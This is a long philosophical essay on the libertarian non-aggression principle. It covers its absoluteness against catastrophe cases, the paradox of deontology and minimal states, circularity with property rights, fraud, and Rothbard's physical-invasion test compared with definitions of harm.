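In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Zwolinski (2013) uses two cases to test whether the ban on aggression is absolute. In the first, he could save the whole world by lightly scratching someone's finger. In the second, a very small tax on billionaires would pay for vaccines that save the lives of tens of thousands of desperately poor children. Under an absolute ban, both the scratch and the tax are wrong.

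Friedman had described a similar case, in which an asteroid will kill everyone unless somebody steals a piece of equipment worth $100. Libertarians often told him that the owner would surely consent, so he made the owner an old man who is tired of life and not very fond of other people. Friedman says he would steal the equipment.

Some libertarians object to the use of such cases. Kinsella (2026) recalls that Rothbard was impatient with "arcane and esoteric problems", though libertarians still debate many of them, and Rothbard himself relied on an imaginary society that executes redheads. The philosopher J. C. Lester, in *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism*, says that the principle is about the real world and not every world we can imagine. That is a reasonable reply to the finger case, but stealing equipment to stop an asteroid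 is physically possible, and taxes already pay for vaccines.

Lester also argues that taxes slow economic growth, and that this growth would probably have produced new vaccines eventually. But children can die for lack of vaccines that already exist. If the objection to the tax is that it would cause more deaths than it prevented, evidence that it prevented more would remove the objection. An absolute ban would not depend on such evidence.

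George H. Smith, a libertarian historian of ideas, replies in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013) that the principle is a test of whether an act is unjust, not of whether it is morally wrong. In the second part of the essay, he imagines a mother who can feed her starving child only by stealing from a grocer. He thinks the theft might be morally justifiable but is still unjust, so she owes the grocer compensation. By the same reasoning, Zwolinski should scratch the finger and then compensate the person he scratched.

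Smith thus keeps an absolute rule about justice, but people can no longer rely on it alone to decide what to do. His view also has an awkward result. He says that if the mother had a right to the food, the grocer would wrong her by using force to stop her. Since she has no such right, the grocer may presumably stop her, and by the same reasoning the owner of the finger may fight off the person trying to save the world.

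Dominiak and Wysocki (2025), in *Anarcho-Capitalism, Minarchism, and the Paradox of Deontology*, describe a better way to handle such conflicts. They cite an American case from 1910 in which a crew kept their ship tied to another man's dock during a storm. The crew acted properly, but the dock owner still received compensation for the damage. They conclude that a stronger duty can override a right without destroying it, so the owner may lose the right to resist by force but keep a claim to payment. On this view, the owner of the finger could demand compensation from Zwolinski but could not use force to stop him.

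Smith was much less accommodating about the tax. He called it unjust whatever the money was for, and told Zwolinski to raise the money from charity or rob the billionaires himself and risk prison. Charity is better if it works, but it may fail and leave the children to die. In that case, if a mother may steal to save one child, it is hard to see why taking $1,000 from a billionaire to save many could not be morally justifiable too. Smith could still call the tax unjust, but he would then have to admit that injustice is sometimes the right choice.

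In *More on Non-Aggression* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), Zwolinski accepts "a very strong presumption against coercion" and rejects only the claims that nothing can defeat it and that nothing else matters to justice. Smith objected that Zwolinski gives no test for which exceptions are legitimate. He also warned that many classical liberals had treated liberty as a presumption, and that governments, which decided the exceptions, had made so many that the presumption came to mean very little.

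This history is a good reason to be careful about who decides, but it doesn't show that there are no exceptions. Smith has no exact test either for the thefts he considers morally justifiable. He also asked whether the ban on rape is merely a presumption. Zwolinski could answer that the strength of a presumption depends on the act, so a small benefit might justify a scratch, while nothing remotely likely to happen could justify a rape.

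In *The Bleeding-Heart Absolutist Strikes Back* (Cato Unbound, 2012), Roderick Long doubts that the word "absolute" helps much here. He compares a right to hit anything with a right to hit anything except people. The second right covers less, but it may be just as absolute. Similarly, a libertarian could call the ban on aggression absolute and define it to exclude acts that prevent a catastrophe. People would then have much the same disagreement, but about which acts the ban covers.

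### One aggression to prevent five

The ban on aggression faces a different problem when breaking it would prevent other people from breaking it, rather than prevent a disaster such as an asteroid strike, which violates no one's rights. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes five people who are each about to murder a different victim. Someone can stop all five murders, but only by killing a sixth person.

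If Paul kills, he commits the only murder, whereas if he does nothing, other people commit five. Someone who wants as few murders as possible would therefore tell Paul to kill. Someone who regards the ban on murder as a side constraint counts only the murders Paul himself would commit, and so would tell him to refrain. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology: if murder is so bad, why not choose the option with fewer murders?

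A common answer is that each person has a duty not to murder, rather than a duty to reduce the number of murders. Dominiak and Wysocki defend this answer against a harder case, in which one person would commit all the wrongs. A man can either steal one wallet today and never steal again, or refrain today and steal five wallets later. They reply that he can rationally want to obey the rule today, even if he knows he will break it later. A simpler reply is that he should not steal any wallets, since the later thefts are also up to him. Paul has no such option, because he cannot refrain on behalf of the five murderers.

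Telling Paul to refrain means letting five people die to avoid wronging one. It also makes it hard to say what anyone else should hope for. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) argues that if Paul ought not to kill, we should apparently prefer the five killings to the one, a strange preference. Friedman illustrates an alternative with a case in which a madman is about to shoot into a crowd, and the only way to stop him is to take a rifle from an owner who has refused to lend it even to save hundreds of lives. A believer in absolute rights could hope that somebody takes the rifle and still disapprove of whoever does, a position Friedman finds consistent but uncomfortable.

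The view that Paul should kill also has problems. Friedman imagines a sheriff whose town will lynch three or four innocent suspects unless he frames and hangs one innocent man. Friedman would refuse to frame the man, and he would also refuse to steal your $100 rifle to prevent a thief from taking $200 from him, even though stealing it would halve the total value stolen. If people may violate rights whenever this prevents more violations, nobody's rights are secure against other people's threats. A gangster could give Paul a reason to murder you by credibly threatening to murder five others.

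These examples also count against a general policy of minimising aggression. Lester proposes a more limited version, which would minimise aggression only when people cannot avoid interfering with each other, as when one person needs a fire and the smoke bothers a neighbour. He could say that the rifle theft is different, because Friedman can leave your rifle alone. But under this restriction, the policy does not permit Paul to kill either, since he can leave the sixth person alone.

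Friedman himself would "perhaps" frame an innocent man to save a million lives, but not if it saved only one or two more lives than it took. Many people would probably agree, but it is hard to say where the line falls. If saving 1,000 people justifies framing him and saving 999 does not, one extra life seems to make an implausibly large difference. The line may be vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, but then people who draw it must accept that in some cases they cannot tell what is right.

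### The dispute over a minimal state

Libertarians face this problem in debating whether to have a government. Minarchists want a minimal state that only protects people's rights. Anarcho-capitalists want private firms to provide protection instead, because even a minimal state taxes people and forbids competitors. Dominiak and Wysocki argued in 2022 that minarchists contradict themselves by saying both that people have a right not to be treated this way and that the state may violate that right.

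Wójtowicz (2025), in *Libertarianism, Individual Rights, and the Paradox of Deontology*, answers with a thought experiment about the leader of a libertarian party who governs a minimal state and could abolish it. In this scenario, other places have tried anarcho-capitalism 100 times. Neighbouring states conquered 42 of them. In 27, private defence agencies fought until a new state emerged, and in 19 the agencies formed a cartel that became one. Anarchy lasted in the other 12, but with far more murder and theft than in nearby minimal states. Wójtowicz thinks a leader who cares about rights should keep the state. Wójtowicz would let accountable public institutions violate rights to prevent a greater number of violations, but only for as long as the evidence supports this.

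He accepts that it seems wrong to kill one person to prevent several murders, but he thinks a minimal state differs in five ways: its taxes are much milder than the murders they prevent, everyone can expect to gain from it, the public can supervise it, its demands are predictable, and it may greatly reduce the total amount of aggression.

To illustrate the expected gain, he imagines two inspectors at a medicine factory. One deliberately lets through three poisoned tablets per million, and offers to stop if the other will let through one per million. If she agrees, the risk from each tablet falls from three in a million to one in a million. Every patient would want her to accept, because nobody knows who will get a poisoned tablet. This makes the case quite different from killing a particular person for his organs.

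In their 2025 reply, Dominiak and Wysocki withdrew the charge of contradiction because they now think that a stronger duty can override a right. They still reject Wójtowicz's conclusion, saying that he merely assumes that people who value rights should want fewer violations overall, whereas such people want to avoid committing violations themselves. This objection is fair against his more general argument, but not against the inspectors example, where he appeals to a judgement that many readers will share.

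Dominiak and Wysocki also claim that Wójtowicz's position undermines itself. They argue that the first inspector's poisonings are so bad because he has a duty not to poison people, and that if everyone kept this duty there would be no violations at all. But Wójtowicz can agree that the inspector has this duty and deny that such duties are absolute. The inspector is not going to keep it, so the choice is between three deaths and one. Dominiak and Wysocki add that their morality is superior because it condemns every violation, including the second inspector's. But a pacifist's morality also condemns self-defence, and few libertarians would call it superior for condemning more acts.

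Wójtowicz's argument is weaker when he moves from tablets to governments. The 100 failures are imaginary, so they show what could justify a state, not that any state is justified. A fall in total crime also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains, since a hermit whom nobody would ever rob still has to pay the tax. Even if the people who do gain would have agreed to the tax, that is not the same as agreeing to it, and libertarians would not let a private security firm bill people for protection they never ordered.

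His principle also counts only rights violations, and a disease violates nobody's rights. It would therefore allow a tax to prevent murders but not Zwolinski's tax to pay for vaccines, even if the vaccines saved more lives. Most of his reasons for tolerating a minimal state apply to the vaccine tax as well, since it would be mild, predictable and open to public control. The main difference is that the billionaires would get little or nothing in return, so he would have to explain why those who pay must also benefit.

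## Whether aggression can be defined without a theory of property

Anarcho-capitalists and minarchists call taxation aggression because they think it takes what rightfully belongs to the taxpayer. People who think the government has a right to the money disagree. The non-aggression principle cannot settle the dispute if identifying the aggressor requires first knowing who owns the money. Critics therefore accuse libertarians of circular reasoning when they use the principle to defend property rights.

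### The man in the field

In an example from Zwolinski, a man, A, is crossing an empty field when another man, B, leaps out from behind a bush and hits him over the head with a club. B looks like the aggressor, but if he owns the field and A is crossing it without his consent, libertarians would say that A aggressed first, by trespassing. The two men make the same movements whether or not B owns the field.

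Most libertarians would consider clubbing a trespasser far too severe, but the example works just as well if B takes A by the arm and marches him to the gate. B is removing a trespasser if he owns the field, but committing an assault if A owns it or it is common land.

One response defines aggression in purely physical terms, as being the first to use or threaten force against someone's body. B is then the aggressor no matter who owns the field, because A has touched nobody. In *Fun game* (Bruenig, 2014), the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig argued that anyone who followed the principle would have to give up owning anything outside their own body. Strictly speaking, people could still own a field, in the sense that others ought to keep off it, but no owner could drag a peaceful trespasser away. Nor could Jones seize Smith's arm to get his stolen watch back, since Smith took it without touching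 him.

Zwolinski's longer article *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016) notes that battery in the common law extends beyond the body itself to offensive contact with things closely connected to it, such as a hat or a purse. A ban on battery would protect the purse in someone's hand, but not the car in their drive or a field a mile away.

The other response is to define aggression as the violation of rights. Philosophers call this a moralised definition, because it contains a judgement about who has a right to what. It covers trespass and pickpocketing, but nobody can then apply the principle without a separate account of which rights people have. "Murder" is a moralised word in the same way. "Do not murder" is a good rule, but two people who disagree about whether killing in war is murder cannot settle the question by appealing to the rule.

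Rothbard seems to have wavered over whether non-aggression is a starting point. He opens a chapter of *For a New Liberty* by resting libertarianism on the single axiom of non-aggression, but Zwolinski observes in *Libertarianism, Oversimplified* (2024) that Rothbard later in the chapter rests it on two axioms, self-ownership and homesteading. The second version avoids the circle because it derives non-aggression from those axioms. Block, in his 2025 defence of Rothbard, also bases the theory of ownership on principles other than non-aggression: homesteading, legitimate transfer and free association.

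### Agreeing about aggression, disagreeing about property

In *The Dialectical Impotence of the Non-Aggression Principle, Redux* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2013), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that even if the principle were true and nothing ever outweighed it, it would not give libertarians a winning argument, because their opponents can accept it too. A defender of the state can say that citizens who keep money they owe to a legitimate government are stealing it. A socialist can say that factory owners are withholding what belongs to the people as a whole.

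Brennan's real-life example is Tom Christiano, a democratic theorist at the University of Arizona. Christiano believes in private property, but he thinks governments have some rights of control over it and that, in some countries, the money collected in tax belongs to the government. Block, whose version of the principle protects only "legitimately owned property", could answer by defending his theory of ownership or by finding a mistake in Christiano's. He could not appeal to non-aggression, because Christiano can say that he opposes aggression too.

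This does nothing to show that Christiano is right. He also needs an argument that the money belongs to the government, and a socialist who calls profit theft needs a similar argument about factories. But Brennan goes a little too far when he says that everyone can accept the principle. A mayor might admit that a shop belongs to the shopkeeper and still want to seize it because a clinic would do more good on the site. That mayor has to reject an absolute ban on aggression, however it is defined.

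### Whether the principle can still be a foundation

Kinsella accepts most of this objection. In *The relation between the non-aggression principle and property rights* (2011), he grants that taking an apple from your hand by force is aggression only if the apple is yours. He concludes that property rights are more basic than non-aggression, which is one reason he does not call the principle an axiom.

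Kinsella thinks that much of the confusion comes from treating bodies and other things alike. For bodies, he argues, opposing aggression and believing in self-ownership are the same idea, because each person is the obvious owner of their own body. For apples and fields, one has to find the owner first. The principle is therefore shorthand for a theory in which people own themselves and the first user of an unowned thing owns it. He says that anyone who rejects the theory should propose a better rule for assigning property.

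His answer avoids the circularity if he can defend the first-use rule without calling rival rules aggressive. But it makes the principle shorthand for a theory of property, so the principle cannot also be the foundation of that theory. Bodies are also a less simple case than he suggests. The man in the field was hit on the head, but whether B wronged him depends partly on who owned the land. Kinsella allows for such cases by saying that people own their bodies only *prima facie* (unless there is a reason to the contrary), since they can forfeit their rights by aggressing. But if trespassing counts as aggression, people's protection against bodily force depends on disputed rules about land.

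Lester takes the more ambitious approach of defining liberty and aggression before property. He treats aggression as proactively interfering with other people, and favours whatever rules minimise it. This is the right order for a foundation, since it derives the rules of property instead of assuming them. But interference is hard to measure. If A has always walked across an unowned field and B now wants to plant it with wheat, each interferes with the other. Lester needs to compare what A loses by walking round with what B loses by not planting, and people who disagree about property will probably disagree about that comparison too.

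David Gordon defended the principle in two articles for the Mises Institute. He conceded to Zwolinski that the principle does not determine what property people have, and that "aggression" has to include violations of property rights. The second article answers a harsher critic, Julian Sanchez, who called the principle a tautology. Sanchez reasoned that a right is, by definition, a claim that people may enforce. On his view, if you show that a car is yours, you have already shown that I may not take it without your permission. It adds nothing to say that taking it would be "aggression" and that one ought not to aggress.

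Gordon replied that some people want to use force for reasons that have nothing to do with rights. Someone might favour taking money from billionaires and giving it to the poor because this would increase happiness, without believing that the poor have any claim to it. Someone else might believe that the billionaires have a right to their money, but that a large enough gain in happiness overrides that right. The principle excludes both views, because it allows force only in response to a violation of rights.

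Gordon is right that this is not a tautology, and his reply would also exclude the mayor's plan for the clinic. But he admits that it does not exclude the view that the poor have a right to some of the billionaires' money. The principle could still serve as one premise among others, with a libertarian theory of rights added to it. Its distinctive claim would then be that *only* a violation of rights can justify force, which the examples of Friedman's asteroid and Zwolinski's vaccine tax put in doubt. Zwolinski's position is close to Gordon's concession. In *The NAP is Back!*, he says that libertarians need not reject the principle after all, but cannot base a theory on it.

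In an April 2026 lecture, *The Role of the NAP in the Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Dominiak proposes another role for the non-aggression principle. He quotes Zwolinski's complaint that property rights follow from the principle, "which itself logically follows from property rights", and hypothesises that the principle is a theory of wrongdoing. It would identify which types of behaviour can infringe rights, while another part of libertarian theory would determine who has which rights.

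Suppose everyone agrees that you own a café. A vandal breaks your window, and a competitor opens next door and takes half your customers. The competitor probably costs you more, but most people think that only the vandal has violated your rights. Your ownership of the café doesn't by itself explain the difference. A theory of wrongdoing might, for instance by holding that only the vandal intruded on your property. If the non-aggression principle supplies such a theory, it is neither circular nor empty. But people still have to know who owns what before they can apply it, and a socialist could apply the same theory to a factory that the whole town owns.

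Other libertarians are still trying to avoid this circularity. Norbert Slenzok's chapter in *Reinterpreting Libertarianism* (Dominiak, Wysocki and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to do so, along with non-aggression and argumentation ethics. A successful proof of property rights from the nature of argument would avoid the circularity, but that proof would then replace the ban on aggression as the foundation.

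### Fraud

Libertarians usually say that people may do as they like with their own property so long as they avoid "force or fraud". Zwolinski asks why fraud is included. Suppose I sell you a fake Renoir that I say is genuine. I have not attacked or threatened you. If you send the police to get your money back, they will be the first to use force. On the physical definition of aggression, then, the principle permits the fraud and forbids the victim to respond with force.

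James Child, a philosopher, had made this argument at length in *Can Libertarianism Sustain a Fraud Standard?* (1994). He compared four ways of getting hold of someone else's property:

- **Force.** My henchmen hold you down while I take your things. You have no chance to accept or refuse.
- **Stealth.** I hot-wire your car at night. Again, you have no chance to decide.
- **Threats.** You do make a decision, but I have violated your right not to be threatened with attack.
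- **Fraud.** You make a decision, and I have neither attacked nor threatened you.

Child's example of fraud is Jack, from the nursery story, who swaps his cow for "magic" beans. Child assumes that Jack is a competent adult. Two con men make him an offer, which he considers and accepts. They lie to him, but he could have doubted them, and competent buyers are expected to judge whether a seller is telling the truth. Libertarians hold adults responsible for their own bargains and generally deny that anyone has to rescue them from bad ones. Child concludes that Jack has no enforceable claim to the cow, and that consistent libertarians must accept a "hard boiled" rule of *caveat emptor*, or "let the buyer beware".

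Libertarians have often tried to classify fraud as a kind of force. Rand called it an "indirect use of force" because the fraudster obtains goods without the owner's consent. Child replied that this depends on what "consent" means. If it means informed consent, Rand has assumed that buyers have a right to the truth, which is the point in dispute. If it means agreement without force or threats, the buyer consented. Another argument is that the fraudster will have to use force to keep the money once the victim finds out, but Zwolinski notes in his 2016 article that the fraudster may have spent it or left the country.

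Another option is to ban fraud under a separate rule. A critic quoted in Bet On It's *Fraud and Punishment* finds the phrase "force or fraud" suspicious for this reason, and asks, "Why not add more 'or's?" Child also questioned why, if the law may protect people from fraud, it should not protect them from exorbitant prices, honest mistakes or lies outside the market. Some of these cases are easy to separate from fraud, since a high price need not involve deception, but others are harder. A car salesman may say that he prefers the red car to the green one across the street, or lie about the lowest price he would take, and few libertarians would want to call the police.

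Kinsella answers in *The Problem with "Fraud"* (Mises Wire) that fraud is a kind of theft. He agrees that merely lying violates nobody's rights. But suppose Karen gives Ethan $20 for a bucket of apples that he knows to be rotten. She hands over the money on the condition that he is not knowingly selling her bad apples. Since he is, the $20 never becomes his, and he is holding her money without her consent. Likewise, you agreed to pay me for a Renoir, so the money I took for the fake is still yours, and the police are recovering stolen property when they come for it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues similarly in the Bet On It post that if coercion means using other people's property without their consent, a ban on fraud follows.

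This is a good reply, and it also helps with the salesman. His taste in colours is unlikely to be a condition of the sale, so lying about it steals nothing. Child suggested that if buyers must look out for false statements, they must also look out for insincere promises, so libertarians could not enforce contracts either. Kinsella can answer this, because on his view enforcing a contract is a matter of establishing who owns what and does not rely on a duty to keep promises.

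It is still hard to decide which conditions a buyer has attached, since people rarely state them. You may have assumed both that the painting was a Renoir and that it would rise in value, but nobody thinks the sale is void if its value falls. At some auctions, everyone understands that buyers accept the risk of a fake. Custom and law can fill in the unstated conditions, but the non-aggression principle cannot. If your condition was that the painting be by Renoir, even a dealer who honestly believes the fake is real has no right to the money, although he has not deceived anyone. Kinsella avoids this result for apples by making Ethan's knowledge part of the condition, but people who buy paintings usually care more about who painted them than about what the dealer knew.

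*The Possibility of Thick Libertarianism* (Christmas, 2016) argues that even when everyone knows where the boundaries of property lie, a judge has to interpret what people did to decide whether someone consented or who started a fight. Pointing a gun crosses no boundary, but it can begin an attack. Whether a man who fishes in a lake is keeping swimmers out depends on what people think lakes are for. Christmas concludes that libertarians need other moral and political ideas to apply the principle at all.

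If libertarians define aggression as physical violence, the non-aggression principle does not ban fraud. If they define it as a violation of property rights, as Kinsella and Caplan both do, the principle can ban fraud, but they need a theory of property first. Gordon thought that Zwolinski had refuted himself by objecting that fraud is not physical violence (his fourth objection) and then saying that aggression includes violations of property rights (his fifth). But the two objections concern different definitions.

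### Freedom and the company town

Rothbard defined freedom, like aggression, in terms of property rights. In *For a New Liberty*, people are free when nobody invades their ownership rights in their own bodies and legitimate property. This definition fits the fact that kidnapping and theft make people less free. It also has the odd implication that a murderer whom a court has rightly locked up is free, because he is not a victim of aggression.

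In his 2026 reply to Block, Zwolinski objects that Rothbard's definition hides conflicts between freedom and property. Suppose the law gives the public a right to cross a private beach. This restricts the owner and gives everyone else more freedom to walk to the sea. Whether or not that trade-off is worthwhile, Rothbard's definition implies that it doesn't exist, because property rights can never limit anybody's freedom. The definition also undermines one of the best arguments for property. Classical liberals have long observed that countries that respect property tend to have more freedom of religion, speech, movement and occupation. This is an interesting discovery only if freedom and property are different things, because otherwise it is true by definition.

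Zwolinski's main example is a society in which a single company comes to own whole cities, entirely through legitimate purchases. As landlord and employer, it decides where the residents live and work, how they dress, and what they may read or say. Life there would look like life under a dictatorship, but no one has violated anyone's property rights, so on Rothbard's definition the residents are free. Zwolinski does not predict that libertarian policies would lead to this, though he points out that American employers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries ran company towns, where they owned the houses, shops and schools and sometimes issued the currency.

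A follower of Rothbard could reply that the residents agreed to the rules and can leave. This distinguishes the town from most dictatorships, at least for adults who chose to move there and have somewhere else to go. The reply is less convincing for people born in the town. A better reply is that the residents are unfree in the ordinary sense, but the company has not wronged them. This keeps the non-aggression principle intact. But libertarians who give this reply can no longer say that freedom consists only of respect for property, and they have to explain why property should take priority over freedom when the two conflict.

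Herbert Spencer imagined the extreme case in *Social Statics*, in a passage that Zwolinski quotes in his 2016 article. If one piece of land can become private property, he argued, so can every other piece, until the whole earth has owners. People without land would then have no right to be anywhere. "They are all trespassers", Spencer wrote, and the owners could justly expel them from the earth. He took this as a reason to reject exclusive ownership of land. Under the moralised definition of aggression, a landless man who had never touched anyone would be an aggressor wherever he stood without permission.

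## Harm and physical invasion

Even people who agree about who owns what need to know which acts violate an owner's rights. Everyone affects other people's bodies, possessions and prospects by talking, breathing and opening shops. Banning all such effects would make life impossible, so the non-aggression principle needs a test for which ones count as aggression. Harm is one possible test, but Rothbard rejected it and proposed that the only legal test should be whether someone had physically invaded another's person or property.

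### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi divide this principle into two claims, that preventing harm is a reason for coercion and that there are no other reasons. Neither claim means that society should forbid everything harmful, since a reason for coercion may be too weak to justify it.

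Mill's harm principle resembles the non-aggression principle in ruling out laws that protect adults from their own vices. But Mill's principle can justify force against people who have attacked nobody. He thought the law could make witnesses testify and hold people responsible for failing to save a life. He also accepted that much harm is lawful. The winner of a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, but Mill thought the losers had no right to be spared it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

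### The rival suitor and the better razor blade

Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, complained that lawyers and political theorists, including Mill, had replaced the precise idea of physical violence with the vague idea of harm. In his first example, Jim is about to win Susan's hand when Bob appears and wins her instead. Bob has surely done Jim great harm. Rothbard asked whether Jim could get a court order against Bob's very existence if harm is enough to justify legal action.

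Mill could answer that Jim's harm is a poor reason for coercion. He would then need another principle to explain why, and his own appeal to "the general interest" is imprecise. Rothbard's simpler explanation is that Bob has not touched Jim or anything Jim owns, and that Susan may marry whomever she likes.

In the second example, A sells razor blades successfully until B brings out a Teflon-coated blade that prevents cuts, and A's business loses much of its value. Rothbard defended B by appealing to property rights rather than to the better shave shoppers get. He argued that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, because its value depends on what other people are willing to pay, and their money is their own. This is a good argument, because if A had a right to the value of his business, his customers would wrong him by shopping elsewhere.

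The term "physical integrity" is slightly misleading, because an owner's right must cover exclusive use of the property as well as its physical condition. A thief may keep a stolen watch in perfect condition, and a stranger may park on a lawn without marking it. Rothbard explains that the parked car takes up space the owner can no longer use. Under this broader right, A still has no complaint against B, since A can use his factory and his stock exactly as before.

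Hoppe defended the physical test on practical grounds, arguing that a rule is of little use to people who cannot know whether they are obeying it. People can usually tell beforehand whether they are about to cross someone's boundary, but they cannot tell how their choices will affect the price of everybody's property.

Rothbard's test also covers wrongs that do very little harm. He agreed with the courts that spitting in someone's face or pulling off their hat is battery, and quoted an English chief justice's 1704 statement that "the least touching of another in anger is a battery." Someone who lets himself into an empty house and leaves everything as he found it may also do the owner no harm, particularly if the owner never finds out. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that a narrow harm principle does not account for familiar wrongs that most liberals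 would want to prohibit. He would replace it with a principle based on each person's sovereignty over themselves.

### Three definitions of harm

Harm would be a better test if philosophers could define it exactly. Under the leading definition, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley objected with an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the definition implies that Batman harmed Robin, even though Batman seems merely to have failed to give him a present.

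Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin, though only a little. A thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient harms the patient by preventing a benefit, and Hanna thinks Batman also harmed Robin this way by keeping the golf clubs. He adds that, under the definition, a failure to help is a harm only if the help would have come but for some event, such as a change of mind. The definition also leaves open how strong the moral reasons against a particular harm are. This may be a reasonable account of harm, but if the law banned harming people in this sense, Batman would be liable for withholding a present he had never promised, which few libertarians would accept.

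The same definition can also miss real harms. In an example from Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), one man breaks your arm, but if he had not, another man would have torn it off at the same moment. You are no worse off than you would otherwise have been, yet the first man has obviously harmed you. An LSE announcement, *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), describes a broader objection by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student there. He argues that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, the definition fails in ordinary cases, such as a punch, as well as in unusual ones like the broken arm.

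On another definition, people suffer harm when they become worse off than they were before. This gives a better result for Robin, who has the same golf clubs as yesterday. But suppose a man with a cold will recover today unless someone warms his room by a few degrees. Someone does, and the cold lasts another day without getting worse. As Rabenberg says, that person seems to have harmed him, although he is no worse off than before. Rabenberg therefore adds that people also suffer harm if something prevents them from improving and leaves them badly off.

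This revision deals with the cold but not with Rothbard's examples. The razor-blade seller has less money than before, and less than he would have had if his rival had stayed out of the market. Both definitions therefore count him as harmed, so neither can define aggression.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm, for the purposes of law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. This definition excludes competition, because a competitor sets back a rival's interests without wronging him. The obvious counterexamples are injuries that nobody wrongfully inflicted. Hanna quotes Bradley's remark that a boulder harms the person it falls on in just the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. A woman who justifiably shoots an attacker also harms him, though she does him no wrong.

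Feinberg recognised that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but he wanted to define the narrower sense that lawyers need, so the boulder does not refute him. However, his definition is moralised. We must decide whether Bob wronged Jim before we can tell whether Bob harmed him in this sense, so the harm cannot explain why the act was wrong.

Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, concludes that a moralised definition of harm makes the harm principle nearly redundant. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people can harm others by failing in a duty to improve their situation. Raz believed that governments have a duty to provide people with valuable ways to live, so he could say that government coercion for this purpose prevents harm. A medieval inquisitor could say the same about saving souls, and Tahzib admits that only a further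 restriction on acceptable moral theories would exclude this argument. Brennan found the same weakness in moralised definitions of aggression, which socialists can adopt as easily as libertarians.

Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, examined moralised and welfare-based definitions of harm and argued that none yields a plausible version of Mill's principle. This supports Rothbard's search for a different test, provided that his test can work without the concept of harm.

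### Radio waves

The following table sorts five cases by whether anything physically crosses a person's boundary and whether anyone suffers harm in the ordinary, non-moralised sense.

| Case | Physical crossing? | Harm? | Rothbard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on someone | Yes | Little or none | Aggression |
| Selling a better razor blade | No | Yes, to the rival seller | Permitted |
| Defamation | No | Yes, often serious | Permitted |
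| Radio waves crossing a house | Yes | None known | Permitted |
| Slow poisoning | Yes | Yes, severe | Aggression, once proved |

Rothbard judges every case except radio waves by whether something physically crosses a property boundary. Radio waves pass through everyone's walls without permission, and instruments can detect them, so a strict ban on physical invasion would end broadcasting. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard avoids this result by arguing that "we must refine our concept of invasion" to cover only crossings that interfere with an owner's use or enjoyment of their property. Nobody can see, hear or feel radio waves, and he says that they do no harm, but he would forbid them if someone proved that they caused cancer.

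Rothbard still needs the idea of harm. He counts a physical crossing of a boundary as aggression if people can perceive it, even if it does no damage, which explains why spitting is forbidden. But he counts an imperceptible crossing as aggression only if it proves harmful. He applies this rule to invisible gases and requires strict proof that a particular polluter injured a particular victim.

Rothbard uses harm as an additional condition, so an act that crosses no boundary is still permitted however much harm it does. Bob may still marry Susan, and B may still sell his blades. Rothbard's objection that Mill's principle is too broad therefore still holds, but his objection that it is too vague now applies to his own theory as well. He admits this vagueness in the case of sound, which also crosses boundaries, when he says that only excessive noise is unlawful, "however vague the concept".

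The revised test is also harder to comply with than the one Hoppe defended. A broadcaster knows that her signal will enter other people's houses, but she may not know whether scientists will one day find it dangerous. If they do, she will have been committing aggression for years without any way of knowing it.

People can also object to an invasion that they would never notice and that does them no harm. Suppose a doctor secretly releases an odourless vaccine into a sleeping man's bedroom. It protects him from a disease and has no side effects. Rothbard's revised test seems to permit this, yet most people would say that the doctor should have asked. They would say, much as they would about spitting, that it is the man's body and he did not agree.

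Rothbard also defended broadcasting by arguing that if Jones is the first to transmit at 1200 kilohertz, he homesteads that wave as far as it travels, even through Smith's house. Smith has never used the frequency, so Jones takes nothing from him, and Smith cannot object to a harmless broadcast. But on this argument, whether a physical crossing is an invasion depends on who owns the wave, and Rothbard still made an exception for waves that injure Smith.

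### Threats, harassment and psychological injury

Rothbard's 1963 axiom also covers threats, which may involve no contact, so anyone applying the physical test has to treat them as the beginning of an invasion. Rothbard follows the law in distinguishing battery, the invasion of someone's body, from assault, which is making someone expect a battery. He counts a threat as assault only if an overt act, such as pointing a gun, makes the battery seem imminent. Insults, violent language and vague threats about the future do not qualify.

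Suppose that a gangster writes to a shopkeeper that he will burn down her shop next month unless she pays him. The threat is specific and believable, but the harm is not imminent. If she pays, Rothbard can say that the gangster took her money without her free consent. If she refuses and spends the month in terror, the letter does not seem to count as an assault under his 1982 test, although it is clearly the kind of threat that his earlier axiom forbade.

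Harassment need not involve a threat. A man might follow his former wife through the streets every day, wait outside her office and telephone her every night, until she can no longer sleep or work. The calls might count as an invasion of her home, since Rothbard quotes a legal scholar who lists repeated telephone calls among nuisances. But the man does not invade her property by standing in the street. A follower of Rothbard could reply that in a libertarian society every street would have a private owner, who could send him away. Her safety would then depend on whether the owner chose to do so, and the owner might be her former husband.

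Rothbard also approves of the courts' usual practice of awarding damages for emotional harm only when it results from a physical invasion. A teacher could therefore claim for his distress if a stranger spat on him, but he could claim nothing if the stranger falsely accused him of abusing children, even if he lost his job and had a breakdown. Rothbard could still condemn the lie, and he would let people refuse to deal with the accuser.

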